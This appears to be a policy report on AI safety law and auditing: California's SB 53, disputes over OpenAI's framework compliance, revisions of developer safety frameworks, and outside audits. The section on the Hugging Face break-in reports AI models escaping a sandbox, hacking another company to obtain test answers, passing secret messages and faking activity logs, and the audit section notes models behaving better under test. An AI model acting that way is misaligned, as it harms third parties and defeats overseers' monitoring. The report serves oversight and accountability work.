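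The loss of trust can be large. Suppose a rival puts the chance of a real danger at 20%. A real danger would trigger every test, and each test also has a 10% chance of a false alarm. If the laboratory names one test in advance and it raises an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to 71%. If the laboratory runs ten independent tests and shows only one that raised an alarm, the rival should raise its estimate to only 28%, even if the warning is sincere. With no real danger, ten tests would still produce at least one false alarm 65% of the time. In the model, the remedy is for rivals to be nearly able to verify the evidence themselves, which would be easier if they ran similar tests.

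A warning that rivals believe can also speed up their work. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a laboratory that can warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing verifiable evidence of it. The warning helps people prepare defences, but it also gives a rival some idea of how far the laboratory's research has progressed, and the rival may respond by investing sooner. Subsidies for reporting produce more warnings, but under some conditions they also make each warning more likely to speed up the rival.

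In the model, a laboratory that warns only to prevent an accident that would harm everyone will do so only when it expects the benefit to outweigh the harm from a faster race, so its warnings reduce the risk overall. A laboratory that also wants a subsidy or good publicity might warn even when doing so increases the risk. Neither model has been tested on real laboratories.

Adding a confidential channel can make rivals less likely to speed up after a warning. Participants in the risk-modelling workshop similarly favoured sharing general findings widely and sensitive details only with trusted technical bodies. The public would then have to rely on those bodies to judge whether a developer had reported everything it knew.

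## Published safety frameworks under California's SB 53

After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI developers published safety frameworks. A safety framework explains how a developer assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. At first, no law required a developer to follow its own framework.

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, made published safety frameworks binding on the largest developers from 1 January 2026. Developers still write their own frameworks, so a careful developer and a careless one can both comply while promising very different things. The public can tell the two apart only if the promises are specific and someone notices when a developer breaks one.

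### What the law requires

SB 53 defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A "large" frontier developer and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in combined revenue the previous year.

The law is about "catastrophic risk", a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

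The table lists the four main documents that developers have to produce, based on the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

| Document | Who produces it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers | By the time they release a model | The public |
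| Summary of risks from internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | The Office of Emergency Services |

The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model becomes dangerous, the safeguards applied at those thresholds, and the risks from models the company uses internally. In its transparency report, a large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders were involved. Developers can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but they must explain why and keep the unredacted version for five years. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert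 a suitable authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A large developer that makes a prohibited statement, fails to publish or report what the law requires, or doesn't follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the fine. A smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk also breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

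The law also bars developers from punishing employees who report a violation or a serious danger to the authorities or their managers, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed this group. An engineer outside the safety team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report lawbreaking but might not cover reports of dangers that break no law.

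The incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymised, combined information about them each year, starting in 2027. People outside the government therefore could not use the reports to compare developers, even if every developer reported honestly.

### What the law leaves to the developer

A California Assembly committee noted that the bill set no particular standards for the disclosures and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, told *Fortune*, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." Each developer chooses its tests, the score that counts as dangerous and how to respond to that score. It also decides when a model has changed enough to need a new transparency report.

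Existing frameworks vary a lot. In late 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) calls this the most thorough assessment to date. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would have scored 52%. Almost none of the companies set a numerical limit on the risk they would accept or stated the capability level at which they would pause development.

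Companies at both ends of that range could comply with SB 53, as long as they covered the ten topics. The scores help readers see which developers promise more, but they measure the documents, not what the developers do. They also go out of date when a company revises its framework, as several have since.

### Similar rules in New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take a similar approach. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a reportable incident identically, so an incident outside California's definition also falls outside the other two. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report instead of California's 15 days, and raises the maximum fine to $3 million for repeat violations.

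The EU relies more on a regulator. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models must keep a safety framework and review it at least once a year. They must send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

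The AI Office therefore sees more than California's officials do, but the public may see less, because the code requires developers to publish only summaries, and only where necessary. The maximum fines are the same as for the Act's labelling rules. Meta refused to sign the code, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act in some other way, so not signing is weak evidence about a developer's safety.

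### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a developer had followed its framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards at that rating to prevent the model from deceiving its developer or sabotaging its developer's work, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

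OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that its critics had misread it. It said it meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. OpenAI had no definitive test for the ability and relied on indirect ones.

OpenAI may well have intended the rule it described. But outsiders can only read what a company published, and a developer that had skipped the safeguards could have given the same answer. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the side that drafted it, but SB 53 contains no similar rule for safety frameworks. The dispute has not led to a public ruling on what OpenAI's framework meant.

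The Midas Project made a second set of allegations in September, which are easier to check. OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to comply with the law. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI committed in the framework to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and assign it a tier from one to three for each. One of these risks is loss of control, meaning that a model escapes human direction. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

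OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older document, its Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. According to the Midas Project, that framework includes no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI may have assigned the tiers internally, but SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a summary of the results when it releases a model. On the published facts, the second complaint looks stronger than the first, mainly because it concerns a more specific promise by OpenAI.

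### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives OpenAI's account. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from doing so. The models ran in a sandbox whose only internet access was through an internal service for downloading software. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved between machines on OpenAI's network until they reached one with internet access. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in using stolen credentials and other methods.

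Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own, and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced five days later that its models were responsible, but SB 53 may not have required it to tell the state anything.

SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and three of them require actual harm, such as a death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

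In July, Arnold and Llerena thought each part of this definition was uncertain. KQED took the exclusion to cover the test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's narrower reading fits the text better, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking inside a sandbox, not to see whether the models would deceive the company. It was also unclear in July whether the models had hidden what they were doing. According to Mission Local, a late August report by METR and Redwood Research, two AI research organisations, found that the models had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

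The increase in catastrophic risk is still the hardest requirement to satisfy, since the attack hurt nobody and did limited financial damage. But hundreds of AI agents carried out a cyberattack without human direction, which is one of the dangers the definition of catastrophic risk mentions.

On 10 August, before the METR and Redwood report came out, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". His office told Mission Local that SB 53 was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes his earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

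A report to the state would have revealed little anyway. SB 53 requires only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. The developer could have left out how the model escaped, how long the escape went unnoticed and whether there had been earlier warnings.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed cases in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Arnold and Llerena warn that as long as reporting is almost entirely voluntary, companies that share information will attract more scrutiny than those that don't.

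Requiring reports would only partly solve this problem, because the duty to report begins when the developer discovers an incident. Suppose a careful developer's models escape five times and it notices 80% of the escapes, while a careless developer's models escape 15 times and it notices 20%. The careful developer would report four incidents and the careless one three, so someone comparing the totals would wrongly conclude that the careless developer was safer.

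### The state's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), he served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company.

The state brought the suit under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, failed to follow its own internal policies and missed signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped. It also states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has yet tested these allegations.

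OpenAI responded that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). It added that it had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so.

The allegations closely resemble what SB 53 prohibits, namely making misleading statements about managing risk and failing to follow a published framework. California's unfair competition law covers any unlawful business practice, so a breach of SB 53 could also support the state's case. But California had apparently not fined anyone under SB 53 itself by early December. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

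The investigation also showed how hard it is for the state to check a developer's claims. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) describes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is accurate, the attorney general still lacked a full list of incidents four months after the attack. Ordinary readers of OpenAI's framework had much less information than the attorney general.

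### How developers revise their promises

SB 53 also lets a developer avoid breaking a promise by changing it, provided the developer publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. Zhu studied whether readers could tell from developers' explanations what had changed.

Zhu collected every public version of the twelve developers' frameworks that he could find and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions, tracing 710 commitments. He counted a change as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, the threshold that triggered it or how firmly it bound the developer. For each material change, he asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction.

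Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed, and together they contained 392 material changes. Developers did not clearly announce 64% of these changes. They omitted 30% entirely and mentioned 34% only vaguely, for instance by stating that a group of requirements had changed without explaining how.

| Revision | Form of account | Material changes | Not clearly announced | Not mentioned at all |
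|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | List | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Prose | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | List | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Prose | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | List | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | List | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 | List | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | Prose | 24 | 71% | 25% |

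xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them, so it has no score. Anthropic has published several other revisions with every edit marked, but it did not do this for version 3.0, its largest revision. In its account of that revision, Anthropic did not mention that it had dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might require stronger safeguards.

Of developers' material changes to existing commitments, 75% were weakenings, counting removals and moves to another document. Developers announced 70% of weakenings unclearly or not at all, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

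The 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments, and a framework that loosens old commitments can still become stronger overall by adding new ones. With these included, about 48% of all material changes were weakenings, 16% were strengthenings and 36% were new commitments. Zhu coded changes as weakenings if they strengthened a commitment in one way and weakened it in another, but excluding these mixed cases lowers the 75% only to 70%.

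It is less certain that developers announced weakenings less clearly than strengthenings. Zhu's main test for this difference treats every change as independent, although changes in the same revision tend to be alike. A rougher check, which counts revisions instead, finds that weakenings were less clearly announced in seven of the eight, though in some the difference was very small. If direction made no difference, seven or more of the eight would show this pattern about 3.5% of the time.

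The study's biggest limitation is that AI models did most of the coding. A version of Anthropic's Claude made the first pass, and Zhu then reviewed the disputed and uncertain cases. No other person coded the changes independently. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material, but their agreement on which ones developers had announced fell short of the usual standard of reliability. Most disagreements were about whether an announcement was clear or only partial, so the 30% figure for changes that developers did not mention at all is probably more reliable than the 64% figure. Another limitation is that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the revisions to two of the eight frameworks in the table.

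SB 53's requirement that developers justify changes to their frameworks does not seem to have made those changes clearer so far. Developers left 60% of changes unclear in the three revisions from before 2026 and 67% in the five since, though eight revisions are too few to measure the law's effect. A justification explains why a framework changed but need not list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy of the old version would show the edits, though an important change could still be hard to find among trivial ones in a long copy.

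Zhu does not infer that developers meant to hide anything. Employees who write a changelog may be prouder of the new commitments. Either way, readers cannot tell whether a developer has updated an impractical rule or abandoned an inconvenient one.

### What a fine of $1 million can deter

A compulsory disclosure separates trustworthy developers from untrustworthy ones when V ≤ qF, where V is the gain from a false claim, q is the chance of being caught, and F is the penalty. SB 53 caps F at $1 million per violation, so the fine for a single violation can't deter a breach worth more than that, even if the state catches every one. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that can be fined, takes in about $1.4 million a day. Skipping a week of safety tests to release a model sooner could easily be worth more than the fine.

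Suppose skipping the tests is worth $10 million to a developer and the state catches a quarter of such breaches. To offset the gain, the penalty would have to reach $40 million, or 40 violations at the $1 million maximum. SB 53 does not explain how to count violations. The total might get that high if a court treated each skipped test as a separate violation, but if it treated the whole episode as one, the expected fine would be $250,000.

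However, a developer can lose much more than the fine. In the same example, lost customers, a lower share price and other lawsuits would need to cost it $39 million on top of a single fine. For a company worth $500 billion, that is less than 0.01% of its value, so even a slight reaction from investors would be enough. The fine may then matter mainly because it makes a breach official. But investors and customers will react only if they believe a breach took place, and a company can dispute this, as OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.3-Codex shows.

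### Why vague promises are safer

SB 53 penalises developers for breaking their own rules, which gives them a reason to write vague rules that are hard to break. A developer that promises "appropriate testing" can defend almost anything it does, but one that promises to run 200 named tests and delay release if a model passes more than 20 can clearly break that promise.

Compliance records can make careful developers look worse than careless ones. A careful developer that makes 50 specific promises about each model, and keeps each of them 98% of the time, has a 64% chance of breaking at least one per release. A careless developer that makes only vague promises may never commit a breach that anyone can prove. A customer who compared their records would then choose the careless developer.

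The law's good-faith exception does little to help careful developers, because it protects reasonable statements that turn out to be wrong but not failures to follow the framework. A court could still keep the fine for an honest mistake small, since the amount depends on severity.

Higher fines would discourage lying but could also make precise promises riskier. The careful developer in the example expects to break one promise per release. If the state catches a quarter of breaches, the developer would pay an average of $250,000 per release at SB 53's maximum fine, which a large company can easily afford. If the maximum were $50 million, the average would be up to $12.5 million, and its lawyers would probably insist on vaguer wording.

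Some frameworks have already become less specific. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for models that substantially accelerate AI research, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example. It later removed the number and referred only to "historical rates", while announcing that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had committed to continue giving outside researchers and governments access, but later made this optional. Both changes came before SB 53 took effect, so fear of its fines can't fully explain them. A developer may also drop a number because nobody can measure it reliably.

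Developers have some reasons to be specific, since a business customer or insurer may trust a detailed framework more, and assessments such as Stelling and colleagues' give credit for detail. But a legislator who wanted to raise the fines would do better to set a minimum level of detail at the same time. The law could require developers to specify, for each threshold, a test, a score that triggers action and the action that follows. It could also reduce the fine for minor breaches that a developer reports promptly, so that careful developers have less to fear from making precise promises.

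### Adding verification to the written record

The best defence of SB 53 is that it is a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that if legislators set detailed rules now, the rules may soon be out of date, but if they wait, society may be unprotected against serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices and requires them to disclose the evidence, so that governments can check the claims and write better rules later.

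Published frameworks have already proved useful. The Midas Project could point to missing risk tiers only because OpenAI had published a framework that mentioned them. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have answered that the framework was voluntary. Developers may also act on their frameworks. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra after the model reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

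The law as it stands is much weaker on the "verify" half. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to review incident reports, but it does not assign any agency to check whether developers follow their frameworks or grant new power to inspect their systems. According to the California Assembly, an earlier version would have required developers to have their compliance audited by outsiders every year, but the final law only requires them to describe how they use outside evaluators. Some of the Carnegie report's contributors now work for Anthropic, OpenAI or the Office of Emergency Services, which gives them useful experience but also an interest in how California applies the law.

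The report accepts that California needs to strengthen outside evaluation and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would extend reporting to unexpected behaviour and security failures that have not yet hurt anyone, and give officials power to investigate further. SB 53 already requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after, whether to update the law's definitions of which developers it covers. It would take a new law to change what those developers must promise or to send someone to check that they are complying.

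## Safety auditors chosen and paid by AI developers

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, whose administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Each company agreed to have an outside auditor assess its safety controls, which California's SB 53 does not require. But each company picks and pays its own auditor, so a careless developer can look for a lenient one. The public may be unable to tell that developer's audit from a careful developer's.

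### What the six companies promised

The accord is two pages long. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four commitments:

- Internal controls will monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They will cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
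- An internal team will check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board will receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company fixes what they find.

The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates they agreed on.

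| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The last commitment is worded more weakly than the rest. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date.

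The auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract on December 31. The accord doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. The reported commitments don't give auditors a specific right to see models, records or staff, or require anyone to publish the findings. The auditor reports to the board committee, which may be the only body outside management to read the full report.

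If all six companies hire an auditor by the deadline, the public can compare them only by how thorough each audit was and what it found.

### Why the client's money matters

An auditor who reports a serious fault may lose the client. Suppose an auditor makes $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. If a critical report gives the developer a 50% chance of switching auditors, that report costs the auditor an average of $2.5 million in lost fees. A lenient report costs nothing unless somebody exposes it. If the chance of exposure is 5%, it would have to cost the auditor more than $50 million for honesty to be more profitable. TRUSTe had a similar incentive because its fee was refundable.

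The developer can also shop around for a lenient auditor. Suppose its controls are so weak that four in five auditors would fail them. If it privately consults five auditors who judge independently, it has a 67% chance of finding at least one who would pass them, and outsiders would see only the auditor it hired.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this problem comes from factories in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment conducted with the environmental regulator in the state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor each year to measure their air and water pollution.

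Auditors needed relevant degrees and a certificate from the regulator, renewed every two years. They could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificate for filing a false report. Despite these rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000.

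The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a reform with four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
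- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked plants under the usual system, so the researchers could compare the two groups.

| | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings for airborne particles just under the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
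| Repeat checks for airborne particles just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings for all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

"Just under" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat checks found that 59% did. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%.

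Some audit firms, including 15 of the 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more pollution at the plants in the reform than at their ordinary clients. The improvement therefore came mainly from better incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reform than at the others. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this effect, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

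Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. This is probably because the regulator reserved its harshest measures, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for extreme violations, so accurate audits gave other plants little reason to change what they did. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

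### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers introduced the reform as a package because they had too few plants to test each part separately. But they began paying auditors for accuracy a year after the other changes, which provides some evidence of its separate effect. Reported pollution in the reform group jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at that point, while the other group's reports stayed flat. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because something else could have changed at the same time.

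The parts also depend on each other, so a government that copied only one could get much less than the full benefit. Without repeat checks, auditors could have pocketed the higher fee or shared it with the plant in return for future work. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still have helped auditors win work, despite the checks. Randomly assigned auditors might still have skipped measurements if the fee didn't cover the cost.

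The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and checkers might eventually start to collude. They also note that auditors may care more about their reputations in markets with only a few large firms, but that recent American experience suggests reputation is not enough without oversight. They cite a study by Strobl and Xia of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

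### Measuring smoke and judging AI risk

Repeat checks worked in Gujarat because a second team could sample the same chimney a few days later, with the same equipment, and compare the result with a legal limit. No instrument measures the chance that a model will escape its developer's control or help someone make a weapon. Two honest evaluators might choose different tests or disagree about what the same result means. If such events are rare, years could pass before anyone learns who was right. Paying evaluators to agree might only encourage them to give the conventional answer.

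But a safety audit also involves plain facts that a second auditor could check, such as whether the developer ran the described tests on the model it released, whether an alarm reached someone who could act on it, and whether an employee without permission could copy the model's weights. An audit scheme could base the auditor's bonus on accuracy about such facts and exclude the harder judgements.

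An oversight body could also test auditors by planting faults. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by Rahman, in which the person who hires an inspector randomly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. For AI, the oversight body could have a safeguard secretly disabled in a test copy of a developer's system. An auditor who found 14 of 20 planted faults would have an estimated detection rate of 70%. Almost no scheme in this field has such an estimate. Real faults might be harder to find than planted ones, and the developer would have to avoid telling the auditor about the planted faults.

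Audits can also fail because the client prepares for them. Plants in Gujarat knew when their auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment just for the visit. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discuss the "Volkswagen problem" in AI evaluations, named after the carmaker whose diesel engines cut emissions when software detected a test. A developer could show an auditor a safer version of its model than the one its staff use. A model might also behave better when it detects a test, even if the developer is honest.

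Audit reports in Gujarat went to a regulator that had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants in the year before the experiment. Under the accord, by contrast, an unfavourable audit goes to the developer's own board, and no outside authority has to respond.

### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 cover

AI companies can already pay outside auditors to assess them, and business customers often ask for these audits. Promise Legal's *SOC 2 Compliance Roadmap for Startups (2025)* describes SOC 2 as a security audit standard for service companies, such as cloud software vendors. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

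| Mark | What an outsider examines | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Whether a company has suitable controls over its systems and customers' data, such as limits on who can log in | Whether its AI models are accurate, or refuse dangerous requests |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Whether a company has policies, assigned responsibilities and a process for assessing and reducing AI risks | Whether a particular model is safe, or the risk the company accepts is low enough |

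The strength of a SOC 2 report depends on its type and scope. A Type 1 report covers how a company's controls are designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The company decides which of its systems to include, so a report could be useful evidence of how well it protects model weights from theft only if it covers the computers that store them.

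ISO/IEC 42001 lets each company set its own acceptable level of risk. Two developers could assess the same dangerous capability and both hold the certificate, even if one delayed its release and the other recorded its reasons and released the model anyway.

Newer products test the AI itself. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that includes quarterly technical tests. These tests examine the agents' behavior more directly, but the company being assessed still hires the assessor.

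Some firms also help clients prepare for an audit and then conduct it. YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, describes a company that offers compliance software and runs the audit through its own accounting practice. Its customers report finishing SOC 2 audits up to 60% faster. Other accountants review the practice's work, and early contact with an auditor can prevent honest mistakes. But the company might be reluctant to find that evidence collected by its own software was inadequate.

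### The allegations about Delve

Delve is a start-up whose software helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard. In March 2026, the anonymous writer deepdelver alleged in the post *Delve* that the company sold fake compliance to customers, including several AI start-ups. Among other things, the post accused Delve of hosting web pages that listed security measures its customers had never put in place.

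The central accusation against Delve is that it fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper testing, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* gives the number of alleged nearly identical SOC 2 reports as 493.

Delve denies wrongdoing. In a statement reproduced by MEXC, it called the post misleading and inaccurate. It said that it supplies an automation platform and that only independent, licensed auditors issue the final reports. It also said that the supposedly fake evidence consisted of templates to help customers document their own processes. According to The Tech (2026), the founders later called the accusations "a targeted cyberattack from a malicious actor, not a whistleblower", and said they were based on fabricated claims and selected screenshots. Delve also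 left Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, in what one founder called "parting ways".

Similar wording would not by itself prove fraud, because auditors use standard text and companies with similar software may have similar controls. It matters more whether the auditors tested each company's evidence. Delve says that licensed auditors issued the reports, but the allegation is that those auditors approved them with little scrutiny.

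A customer reading one report would have had little chance of settling the question either, because the alleged pattern became visible only when somebody compared hundreds of leaked reports. A public register of reports, with confidential details removed, would let outsiders make such comparisons routinely. IANS notes that companies that relied on flawed certificates could themselves face liability, so an auditor's failure may harm honest customers.

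### How much an auditor should see

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, launched a non-profit called AVERI to promote outside audits of leading AI developers. Its founding idea is that companies should not "grade their own homework" (Fortune, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out how such audits could work.

The proposed audits would cover the whole company. A model can be dangerous before its release, for example if employees use it internally or a thief copies it, and tests of the public version would miss these dangers. Auditors would get secure access to staff, training processes, records of the company's computing use, and the internal workings of models. To protect secrets, only a few members of the audit team could read the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality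 agreement.

Because audits differ in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels:

- Level 1 matches the best current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly describe the properties of a particular system. The researchers recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The researchers recommend it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
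- Levels 3 and 4 demand progressively stronger evidence. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither level is feasible yet.

Publishing the level would help readers distinguish between audits that the accord treats alike. In the example at the start of the report, a 10% chance of detection was too low to deter a false claim worth $10 million. Suppose a level 1 audit has that chance of catching a false claim, while a level 2 audit costs $3 million and has a 30% chance. With the same $50 million penalty, a developer that lied in a level 2 audit would pay $18 million on average, which is more than the claim is worth, so untrustworthy developers would avoid level 2. A trustworthy developer would pay only for the audit and still gain $7 million. These detection rates are invented, though, and a lenient auditor could award level 2 after a shallow inspection.

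Brundage and colleagues therefore want a body to oversee AI auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created in 2002 to supervise the auditors of listed companies. The body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between audit work and industry. They call for urgent work on payment methods that would make auditors less dependent on their clients.

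The full report would go to the company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public could get a summary or a redacted version. A summary can protect real secrets, but it can also leave out the most worrying finding. It would be safer if the auditor wrote the summary and the company had a say only over confidential details.

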